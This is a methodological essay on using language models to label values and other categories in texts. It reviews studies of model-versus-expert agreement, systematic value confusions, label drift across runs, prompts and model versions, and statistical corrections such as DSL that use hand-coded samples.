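An earlier study of VKontakte posts by Milkova and Rudnev gives a good idea of the errors. GPT-4 coded each post five times, and a value counted if it appeared in at least three answers. When experts judged one value at a time, GPT-4 found 89% of the labels that most experts chose (recall), but only 44% of its labels matched theirs (precision). Only 19% matched for universalism, but the experts barely agreed among themselves about that value (kappa was 0.16), so the low figure reflects their disagreement as much as the model's errors. Requiring four answers out of five raised average precision to 53% and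 lowered recall to 80%.

When other experts could assign several values to a post, GPT-4 mistook conservation for openness to change more often than the reverse. The experts placed 314 posts under conservation, the group that contains security, conformity and tradition. GPT-4 gave 31 of these (10%) to openness to change, a more serious error because none of its groups matched the experts'. It made the opposite error in only six of 335 posts. One writer, for example, claimed to follow a healthy lifestyle. The experts coded posts like this as conservation because they took them to express a fear of illness, while GPT-4 seems to have interpreted this one as self-improvement. The experts' label fits the theory, which treats avoiding illness as a matter of personal security, but a reader who didn't know the theory might well agree with GPT-4.

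Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups raised GPT-4's F1 against the experts from 0.53 to 0.64. Milkova and Rudnev conclude that many disagreements were between related values. Some probably were, but coders also match more often by chance with fewer categories, and F1, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for this. The experts' kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on GPT-4's labels and used it to code about 1.1 million posts. Its F1 was 0.71 against GPT-4's labels and 0.53 against the experts' labels. It also picked up GPT-4's bias toward openness to change, assigning that label to 16% of the posts that experts had placed under conservation. Testing the smaller model only against GPT-4's labels would have given the higher F1 and not revealed this bias.

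### Which values models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* examines this kind of error in 21 models. The researchers gave each model 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked it to rank the three values that each text expressed most clearly. They excluded one model that often gave unusable answers. For the other 20, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the reference label was among the three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference label with its first choice 85.9% of the time.

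Half of the errors (50.9%) were between neighbours on the circle of values, compared with 24.4% expected by chance. The researchers estimated the chance figure by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors, which kept the number of errors per value and how often the model wrongly chose each label. When a model confused neighbours, the reference value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. The models had usually identified roughly what the text was about, but a study that keeps only the first choice loses that information.

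Confusing neighbouring values would do limited harm if the errors were equally common in both directions. They nearly were for stimulation and hedonism, but several other confusions went mostly one way.

| Reference label | The models' label | How often | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
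| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

As a result, the models chose universalism for only 5.8% of the texts, although it was the reference label for 10%.

The prompt probably explains part of this. It gave the models the ten English names in a Russian instruction, without definitions, while the human coders had a guide with definitions and examples. A reader who knows only the word "benevolence" is likely to apply it to kindness towards strangers. In 23 texts where at least half of the models had chosen benevolence over universalism, the researchers found that the models had typically reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. The everyday meaning of the names explains the results for tradition and conformity less well, since nothing in the word "conformity" suggests inherited customs. Running the same texts again with definitions in the prompt would show how much the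 missing definitions matter. Until that is done, the 29.5% describes how models use Schwartz's names and is weak evidence of how well they would follow his codebook.

The models also made very different errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B mistook hedonism for stimulation in 71% of cases, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake in 66%. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than unrelated ones, so researchers can't assume that one model's typical errors apply to another.

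The choice of texts makes the task look easier than it is. Two models labelled 43,165 texts, and the researchers kept only the 14,516 (34%) on which the two models agreed. From these they took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. This must have removed many ambiguous texts, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones. The filter was also stricter for some values than for others, since the two models agreed on 58% of the texts that one of them had labelled power, but on only 19% of those that one had labelled stimulation.

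It also means that the reference labels came from models. Gemma matched them more often than the human coders did (85.9% against 78.1% of individual human judgements). This may be because Gemma classifies texts in much the same way as the two models that chose the labels. The higher agreement would show that Gemma is better than people at this task only if the labels were correct.

The human coding shows that the errors don't come mainly from bad reference labels. On the 611 texts where both coders independently chose the reference value, the models' accuracy was 70.6%, barely higher than before, and all eight confusions that recurred across models remained.

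Taken together, the 20 models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. GPT-4 erred in the same direction on the VKontakte posts, where experts had supplied the reference labels. The two studies used different texts, models and reference standards, so their agreement is decent evidence of a real tendency, at least for Russian.

### Testing the labels against the theory

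All these comparisons depend on the quality of the reference labels. Researchers can also test whether a model's labels relate to one another and to facts outside the text in the ways that theories of values predict.

One such prediction is that Schwartz's values form a circle, which the Commission's human labels matched only in part. Milkova and Rudnev tested XLM-RoBERTa's labels against this circle. They drew a map that places values close together if they often occur together, then rotated it to fit the circle as well as possible. The overall match was 0.927, where 1 would be perfect, but the rank correlation was only 0.556, and universalism ended up among the conservation values.

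They suggest that weak civic institutions in Russia push universalist concerns towards family and religion. This is plausible, since some posts combine calls for peace with appeals to defend the country. But GPT-4, whose labels trained the model, assigned universalism far more often than the experts did, and false labels on patriotic posts would move universalism in the same direction. The map is consistent with both explanations.

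A good fit with the circle would show that the labels have roughly the right relations to one another, but they could still all be wrong. If a model moved every label one place round the circle, labelling self-direction as stimulation, stimulation as hedonism, and so on, the fit would be just as good. A good fit is also weaker evidence for a language model than for human coders who don't know Schwartz's theory, because models are trained on text about the theory. A model that has learned that tradition and conformity belong together may assign them together whether or not the text supports both.

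Questionnaires provide evidence from outside the text. A researcher could have 500 people fill in Schwartz's questionnaire, collect their posts, and check whether people who score high on tradition write more posts labelled tradition. A clear correlation would show that the labels carry some information about the people who wrote the posts, but not that they capture tradition in particular. Older people may score higher on tradition and also write more about grandchildren, so a model that labelled every mention of grandchildren as tradition could produce the same correlation.

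A low correlation is even harder to interpret, partly because errors of measurement weaken it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the labels)

With a true correlation of 0.40, a questionnaire reliability of 0.80 and a label reliability of 0.50, the researcher would expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.25. People also may not post about what matters most to them.

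Milkova and Rudnev also compared, more roughly, the frequency of values in the posts with the results of recent Russian surveys. Benevolence and self-direction ranked high in both, and power and conformity ranked low. But stimulation ranked near the top in the posts and security near the bottom, the reverse of the surveys. The researchers point out that people may not express a value as often as its importance to them would suggest. Labelling errors could also produce this difference, because their model overused the group of values that includes stimulation and tended to miss the group that includes security.

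Researchers can also compare groups whose values should differ. The party profiles from the Commission's project are an example, but parties differ in their topics as well as their values. Comparing speeches about a single drug law would be a harder test. A socially conservative party should express more conformity and security, and a libertarian party more self-direction. If the labels show this, they reflect something beyond the topic. However, a model might recognise a party from names or stock phrases and label the speech by the party's reputation, so researchers should remove the names and check whether the difference survives. Even then, the test only concerns averages, and two parties can come out in the right order although many individual labels are wrong.

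The last check is whether the labels reflect values, and not just the topic or tone of a text. *Application of Large Language Models for the Analysis of Value-Patriotic Discourse* describes a test on 456 Russian posts about pride and patriotism. The model reliably recognised explicit patriotism, but agreed with experts much less about which of Schwartz's values the posts expressed. To test for this problem, a researcher can keep the topic constant and vary the value. For example, one person posting about a military parade might remember a grandfather who marched in it, which suggests tradition, while another might enjoy the fireworks, which suggests hedonism. If the model labels both posts "tradition", it is coding the topic instead of the value.

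For tone, the researcher keeps the value constant and changes the attitude towards it. Under the rule that a violated value still counts as expressed, the coding guide in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) assigns "I never went to church" to tradition, and coders record the stance separately. A model that follows this rule should give the tradition label both to that sentence and to "I go to church every Sunday". If it labels only the second sentence, it is confusing the presence of a value with approval of it. (A codebook that counts only endorsed values would require exactly that result, so the test has to follow the codebook.)

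Passing both checks would show that neither topic nor tone alone determines the label. The model could still choose the wrong value, for instance by labelling the post about the grandfather "power". Researchers should still expect labels to be related to topic across a whole corpus, since people who write about crime usually care about security.

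## Whether labels stay the same across runs, prompts and model versions

Suppose a researcher has a language model label 1,000 speeches in March and again in October, and 60 of them get different labels the second time. The changes could have several causes, each of which has its own test. Some labels may have changed by chance, because a model's output is partly random. The researcher may have reworded the prompt. The company that runs the model may have updated it without changing its name, or withdrawn it, so that the researcher used a newer model for the second round.

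| Cause of the change | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Repeat the same prompt with the same model on the same day |
| Prompt wording | Code the texts with several prompts that mean the same |
| Update under an unchanged name | Recode a fixed set of texts at regular intervals |
| Replacement by a new model | Have both models code the same texts |

Label drift is a change in labels caused by the model, its version or its settings. To measure it, a researcher first needs to label the same texts twice on the same day with the same setup, because some labels will change even when nothing else does.

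### Repeating the same prompt

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable word. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable word, but labels can still vary because the chips that run the model calculate in parallel and round their results, which shifts the probabilities slightly. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg explain in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) that these shifts matter most for texts on which two labels are about equally plausible.

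In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give the same labels on repeated runs. They had 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles five times each, at temperature 0, and predict whether each article would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. The headline result is that models gave identical labels on 90–98% of the articles, but the detailed results span a slightly wider range. Most models scored between 88% and 98%, and two small DeepSeek models scored 86% and 76%. Large models were generally no more consistent than small ones from the same company.

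The researchers had chosen equal numbers of positive and negative articles, so these percentages may be too optimistic for a rare value. For example, a model might label 10 of 1,000 texts as showing humility in every run, each of another 20 half the time, and the rest never. About 98% of the texts would get the same label in every run. But each run would mark about 20 texts as showing humility, and the next run would typically mark only about 15 of them again. Kappa between two runs would be only 0.74.

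The same study shows why stability is not evidence of validity. The models' labels matched the news service's own labels for 76% to 88% of the articles, so they captured the tone of the news fairly well. But the prompt asked for predictions of share prices, and the labels predicted those no better than chance. This was mostly not the models' fault, since markets react to news quickly. The agreement between runs was the same whether the labels were taken as measures of tone or as predictions of share prices.

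In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A model's repeated scores for the same essay typically had a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three scores would reduce to 25. Averaging would not correct the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human graders, whose scores were 189 points higher on average.

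Barrie and colleagues repeated each of 12 coding tasks 30 times with GPT-3.5 and found high agreement on most of them. Agreement was lowest when the model had to guess people's votes from profiles that left out their party and ideology. Value labels for very short posts are probably less stable too, because such posts also give the model little information.

### Rewording the prompt

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect labels far more than chance does. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same thing and had two models use them to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the question's meaning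 and identify the type of answer, and worst when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect.

Both prompts listed the six types without defining them. Defining them in a codebook might have narrowed the range, and newer models may be less sensitive. Liu found much less variation when the models judged whether political claims were true, and suggests that models are more consistent when they can rely on outside knowledge. If that is right, value coding should be one of the less stable tasks, because it depends on interpretation.

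Barrie and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their software uses another program to paraphrase the prompt, then calculates alpha as if each paraphrase were a separate coder. For several tasks, including the tone of news articles and the stance of tweets about Donald Trump, alpha fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely even with fairly close paraphrases. Agreement was also lower when GPT-3.5 sorted survey answers into 12 political issues instead of six, so it might also be lower for Schwartz's 19 values than for his original ten. But agreement on both versions of the survey task rose sharply once the researchers removed answers in the wrong format. Researchers with unstable labels should therefore check the format before rewriting the codebook.

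Liu also took the majority label across several prompts, and these majority labels varied much less than labels from a single prompt. This is a simple precaution against a prompt whose wording happens to produce unusual labels. It can't correct a misreading that the model makes under every wording, and it doesn't keep the labels stable when the model changes.

### Updates under an unchanged name

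Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, cites *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as evidence that a commercial model's behaviour changes across versions. Companies have replaced their models many times since then, so the 2023 study is now mainly of historical interest, but silent updates continue. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 under several names and silently updates the model behind those containing "latest".

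Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also describe a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect the statistical significance of later results. Labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers varied less than those from human crowd workers, while labels from the other models varied more. That fits the suspicion that companies were changing their models, but labels also vary by chance from month to month. Only same-day repeats could show how much of the variation is due to chance.

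Sunkavalli checked for silent updates by having every model score the same 12 essays at the start, during and at the end of data collection. The checks found no silent change in the models compared across versions, but they showed that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones. Guo cites a more sensitive method, published by Chauvin and colleagues in 2026, which detects updates from the probabilities a model assigns to words.

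### Replacing one model with another

The evidence on replacements is much better because researchers can run both models side by side. Guo had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and counted how many they rated as acceptable. Sunkavalli compared versions on the Brazilian essays. Zhang and Yang (2026) used research proposals and open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. In each comparison in the table, both models rated the same texts.

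| Old and new model | What they rated | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | 183 papers | Acceptable papers fell from 62% to 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | Acceptable papers fell from 68% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 977 essays | Average score fell by 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 977 essays | Average score fell by 19 points |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | 977 essays | Average score rose by 125 points |
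| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 220 proposals | Average score rose by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 300 proposals | New model gave 93% of them the same score |

Chance explains very little of the change in the paper reviews. Between the two Opus versions, 95 papers went from acceptable to unacceptable and none went the other way. When Guo repeated reviews of a smaller set of papers with the same model, at most five papers switched between acceptable and unacceptable. Even when both versions were told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, the old one accepted 92% of that smaller set and the new one 12%. But the two versions ranked papers in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73), so the new version's stricter threshold for acceptance explains much of the difference.

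Some model replacements change the results less. OpenAI's models accepted few papers in every generation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive MiniMax models differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points when they judged which of two answers was better. But models with similar accuracy can still assign different labels. Two models that each label 80% of texts correctly could disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different texts.

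Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change because each needs a different fix. If the new model rates everything higher or lower, researchers can adjust the scores. If it puts texts in a different order, adjusting the scores won't recover the old order, so they have to rate the old texts again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it for that task. Mistral Small 3.2 did this, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation in its scores but made no difference to the old version. A prompt that was stable with one model therefore needs testing again with its successor.

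None of these studies measured how much value labels drift. Marking a value resembles accepting a paper in that both require a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and a new model version could easily apply a different threshold for "security" or "benevolence". However, some of the shift in reviews may reflect how critical companies want their models to be, which should matter less for value coding. Models from the same family also differ widely in which values they confuse, so we shouldn't assume that a new version will repeat the old one's errors.

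### A rise of six points

Changing models could make a value seem to become more common than it has. Suppose a research group tracks how often companies appeal to transparency in their public statements. In 2025, its model finds the value in 17% of the texts. The model's provider then withdraws it, and in 2026 a new model finds transparency in 23% of that year's texts, an apparent rise of six percentage points. But when the new model recodes the 2025 texts, it finds transparency in 21% of them, so four of the six points come from the change of model.

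| Coder | 2025 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 17% | Not coded |
| New model | 21% | 23% |

Four of the six points come from the change of coder, since the 2025 texts are the same in both rows. The other two are the difference between the years as measured by the new model. If the group has a random sample of 2,000 texts from each year, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.6 points, so there may have been no rise.

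The old model's labels for the 2026 texts, which are missing here, also matter. Suppose the old model is still available and finds transparency in 18% of those texts. Measured with the old model, the rise is only one point, and the change of model accounts for five. Neither split is wrong, because the two models label somewhat different things as transparency, and one of these increased slightly more than the other.

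The percentages also don't show which model is better. The new one may be picking up implied appeals to transparency that the old one missed, or it may be counting every mention of a published report. Guo found something similar in the reviews, where Opus 5.5 listed far more weaknesses per paper than Opus 4.6, and another model judged that the text supported most of them. Even when a new model labels text more accurately, the change can make comparisons over time invalid.

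The difference of four points could also hide much larger changes. The new model might add the label to 5% of the texts and remove it from 1%, or add it to 12% and remove it from 8%. In the second case the models disagree on a fifth of the texts, and any study of which companies talk about transparency may reach a different result. The group should report both the share of texts that gained the label and the share that lost it.

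### Keeping the old model

The simplest remedy is to keep using the same model. Researchers can choose a dated version instead of a name that always points to the newest one, and record the exact prompt and settings. This works until the company withdraws that version. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so a project that runs for several years can't count on any of them staying available.

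Open-weight models solve that problem because researchers can save the files and run them again years later, which is why Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend them. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the labels may still not be identical, since the computing environment can affect them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would count a replication as successful if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average.

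A saved model also keeps its faults, and the quality of its labels can fall as the texts it codes change. A model from 2025 may not recognise a slogan that parties started using in 2027, and it could miss the value behind the slogan more and more often.

### Anchor sets and overlap coding

An anchor set is a fixed collection of texts that every new model version codes. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software researchers, recommends recoding such a set whenever the model, prompt or settings change, then comparing the agreement and the frequency of each label. If the set also has human labels, researchers can check whether the new version agrees with human coders more or less than the old one did.

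In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Corrections based on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, though a single correction could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Yes-or-no value labels need larger anchor sets than scores do, because each label carries less information. If the new model adds "transparency" to 5% of texts and removes it from 1%, the group needs about 290 anchor texts for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the model adds the label to 12% of texts and removes it from 8%, the net change is the same, but the group needs nearly 1,000. Rare values usually need even more, unless researchers include extra texts that express them.

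The choice of anchor texts can exaggerate differences between models. Zhang and Yang built part of their anchor set from clearly good and clearly flawed proposals, and on the full set the new Gemma model seemed stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. If the anchor set is published, later models may also train on it. Opus 5.5, for example, could name the first authors of many published papers from their titles alone. It's safer to keep some of the anchor labels private, although outsiders then can't check them.

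With an overlap period, both models code all the texts from, say, six months. This gives a precise estimate of the gap between them at little cost, provided the researchers start before the old model becomes unavailable. Adding that gap to every earlier year is risky because it can differ between sets of texts. Guo found that the gap between the same two Opus versions was 68 points on one set of papers, 44 on another and 14 on a third. In the transparency example, the adjustment would add four points to the whole series, including a year in which the old model found the value in only 3% of texts.

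Recoding the whole series with the new model avoids this assumption and is probably the best choice for most projects, since running a model costs little. It changes results that people may already have cited, so researchers should keep the old labels and publish both series for the years they share. They also need to check the new model against human labels from early and late years, because it may label recent texts more accurately than old ones. The recoding and the checks will have to be repeated when the model is next replaced.

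### How human projects handle the same problem

Human coders also drift. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared several language models with a single pool of crowd workers. A fair test would include several pools too, and the human coders might then look less consistent.

Still, training can make people's scores very similar. Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had scored, and their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Human projects can also replace coders one at a time, so that a newcomer works alongside people who know the old decisions, whereas switching models changes the coder for the entire corpus at once.

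When a new human coder disagrees with the others, researchers can ask why and retrain that person. The nearest equivalent for a new commercial model is to revise the prompt until the model's labels match existing ones. Matching the old model's labels would reproduce its mistakes, so researchers should use the human labels in the anchor set and test the revised prompt on texts they haven't used before.

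## What labelling errors do to research findings, and how to correct for them

A model can agree well with human coders and give the same labels on every run, yet still lead a researcher to a false conclusion, depending on which texts it mislabels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a conservative party appeals to tradition more than a liberal one does. Human coders would find such appeals in 20% of each party's texts, so the true difference is zero. If the model finds appeals to tradition in too many conservative texts, perhaps because it counts every mention of a church, and misses some in the liberal party's texts, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the conservative party appeals to tradition more.

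| Party | Texts | Coders find tradition | Model finds tradition | Wrongly added | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1,000 | 200 | 280 | 80 | 0 |
| Liberal | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 0 | 40 |

The model agrees with the coders on 94% of the texts, and kappa is 0.82, above the stricter of the customary thresholds. But the researcher would report that tradition appears in 28% of conservative texts and 16% of liberal ones. That difference is highly significant, and labelling more texts would only make the researcher more confident in it.

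If the model had spread the same 120 errors evenly across the parties, it would have found tradition in 22% of each party's texts. Overall, it finds 90% of the texts that express tradition and wrongly labels 5% of the others as expressing it. If these rates were the same for every party, a real difference of 10 points between parties would shrink to 8.5, or 10 × (0.90 − 0.05).

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows with simulated data that a less accurate coder can bias an estimate less than a more accurate one. The coders check 10,000 patient records for bad reactions, and a logistic regression then estimates the effect of a new drug, whose true coefficient is 1.0. A coder who gets a random 15% of the records wrong produces an estimate of 0.62. Another coder is right about 94% of the time but mostly misses reactions among patients on the new drug, which gives 0.37. A third is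 just as accurate but mostly misses reactions among the other patients, which gives 1.43. The random errors still remove over a third of the effect, but they bias the estimate in a known direction, toward zero.

### How often the conclusion changes

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a real case much like the tradition example when they studied about 2,900 tweets by American legislators. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats'. Five language models labelled the same tweets, each with and without examples in the prompt. All ten sets of labels made Republicans look more uncivil, eight of them significantly so. Comparing the models with one another wouldn't have revealed the problem. But their agreement with the human coders was mediocre. The best setup missed 47% of the uncivil tweets, which should have worried a careful researcher before comparing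 the parties.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to false conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

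| Source of the labels | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

If hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and the smallest models' labels did so about 50% of the time. Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because random errors affect both groups alike. The labels from all three models in the table produced one in about a quarter of the cases, so their errors must often have been related to group membership. The larger models' labels missed fewer real differences than the smallest model's, but produced just as many false ones.

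Some of the 31% comes from a strict counting rule. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's counts as a wrong conclusion, although the results barely differ. Two teams of human coders would also produce such cases. False differences were most common, at close to 70%, when the human result had just missed significance. But they also occurred far from the threshold, and the researchers had made the task easier by removing texts on which the human coders disagreed. Models newer than GPT-4o probably do better, though GPT-5.5 was among the models that got the party difference in incivility backwards.

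High agreement with human labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, a combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

Researchers can also get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, this was true for 70%. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant. They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

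Yang had earlier studied the same problem with three other colleagues, and writes in posts about that work that model labels often altered the conclusions of the original studies (Yang, 2025). Fifteen models relabelled the texts of 14 published political science studies, according to an online summary, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*. The results had a different sign or significance from the original in 37% of cases, according to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, from the same website. But alpha between the models' labels and the original ones was only 0.12 to 0.41, so content analysts would have rejected the labels before running any regression. Some of the original labels also came from older classifiers instead of people, so the new conclusions weren't necessarily the wrong ones, and the 37% is best read as a measure of how much the results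 depend on the coder.

Agreement was better in one of Yang and Wang's own reanalyses, of a reading programme trial with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. Eight models graded the same essays, and their scores all showed a significant benefit, but the effects were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human result, although its scores had a lower correlation with the human graders' scores (0.65) than those of the model that agreed best (0.73). Choosing the model with the highest agreement is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the best estimate.

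### Correcting the result with hand-coded texts

Researchers can correct a result without correcting every label. They hand-code a random sample of the corpus, measure how the model's labels differ from the human ones in that sample, and use these differences to adjust the estimate for the whole corpus.

In case C of the earlier examples of agreement, the model marks security in every text that human coders mark and in as many others, so it finds security in 20% of texts and the coders find it in 10%. To correct for this, a researcher hand-codes 1,000 random texts from a very large corpus. In this sample, the model marks 200 texts and the coders mark 100, a gap of 10 points. Subtracting the gap from the model's 20% for the whole corpus gives an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of 0.95 points.

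That is the right answer, but the researcher could have got it without the model. The 10% that the coders found in the sample is already an estimate for the corpus, with the same standard error of 0.95 points, so the model's labels on the other texts did not make the estimate more precise.

They added nothing because simple subtraction takes every label from the model at full value, although only half of them are right. The researcher can give them a weight, w, instead:

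estimate = w × model's share in the corpus + sample average of (human label − w × model's label)

With w = 1, this is simple subtraction. The term in brackets is −1 for the 10% of texts that only the model marks and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09. With w = 0.5, the term is +0.5 for the 10% that both the model and the hand coder mark, −0.5 for the 10% that only the model marks, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05. The estimate is still 10%, but the standard error falls from √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, to √(0.05/1,000), or about 0.71. Hand coding alone would need 1,800 texts for that precision, 800 more than the researcher coded.

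How much a model can reduce the standard error depends on the correlation, r, between its labels and the human ones. With the best weight, the standard error is √(1 − r²) times the standard error from hand coding alone. Here r is 0.67. A model that also marked 10% of the texts, nine in ten of them correctly, would have an r of 0.89 and reduce the standard error to 0.43 points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, is a general version of this correction. Its basic form subtracts the full gap, and later versions choose the weight from the data. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) reaches a similar result by a different route. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, train a statistical model on the hand-coded texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information,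 such as the party. In the security example, the prediction would be 0.5 for a text that the language model marks and 0 for any other. Every text then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of hand coding

The second part applies only to hand-coded texts. The model that predicts each text's label is trained on other hand-coded texts, not on that text itself.

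If the researcher hand-codes 1,000 of 100,000 texts, each text has a 0.01 probability of being hand-coded. A text that the language model marks then counts as 0.5 if no coder has read it, 50.5 if a coder has confirmed the label, and −49.5 if a coder has rejected it. These values don't make sense for single texts, but they average 10% over the corpus, and the researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression.

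Because DSL corrects individual texts, it can handle errors that differ between groups. In the tradition example, the model's overall share is 22% instead of 20%. Subtracting two points from each party's share would leave the false difference at 12 points. DSL instead lowers the conservative share and raises the liberal one, so both come out at 20% on average. With a very large corpus and 500 hand-coded texts from each party, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.7 points, compared with 5 for the hand-coded texts alone.

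### Less bias, but often less precision

These corrections remove bias. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, and DSL fixed this. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied DSL to the legislators' tweets, every estimate moved to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, even for a setup that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets.

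The correction made the estimates less precise. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera simulated a researcher who hand-codes a tenth of the tweets and uses DSL to estimate the difference between the parties.

| Method | Width of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded tweets alone | 0.25 |
| DSL with the best of the ten setups | 0.30 |
| DSL with the worst | 0.46 |

The researcher would have got a narrower interval by using the hand-coded texts alone. A correction can widen the interval when it gives poor labels too much weight, or when there are too few hand-coded texts to estimate the right weight. Combining the labels of three open-weight models narrowed the interval to about the width from hand coding alone, so even three models added little precision.

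Baumann and colleagues compared similar options and found that the rate of false differences was around 10% with 100 hand-coded texts alone, and 30–40% when they filled in the rest of the corpus with uncorrected model labels. DSL and a related method brought false differences down to the expected level, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase arises because a small hand-coded sample can't justify as much confidence as thousands of uncorrected labels seem to.

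According to Yang, DSL needs 600 to 1,000 or more hand-coded texts to be worthwhile. The number needed for a given value depends on its prevalence and the quality of the labels, so researchers should also calculate the confidence interval from the hand-coded texts alone. If the corrected interval is no narrower, the model's labels have not made the estimate more precise.

### What the corrections assume

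To use DSL, a researcher must know each text's probability of being hand-coded, and no text can have a probability of zero. The probabilities can differ, because DSL adjusts for them, so a researcher studying a rare value can hand-code half of the texts that the model marks and 1% of the others. Hand-coding only the marked texts would break the method, because the researcher couldn't detect what the model had missed. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who plan to compare groups to hand-code texts from each group, which meets DSL's requirements as long as the selection within each group is random.

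Convenient samples don't meet the requirement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn against hand-coding the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts. A sample from one year's speeches can't correct labels on the next year's, because the model's errors may have changed. Texts that the researcher used to revise the prompt are also unsuitable, as they are for testing the prompt.

The corrections also assume that the human labels are correct, which researchers dispute when coders disagree. If the coders read too much tradition into conservative texts, DSL will reproduce their bias in its estimates, with confidence intervals that look valid. Hiding the party's name from the coders would help reduce this bias.

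### When a text has no single right label

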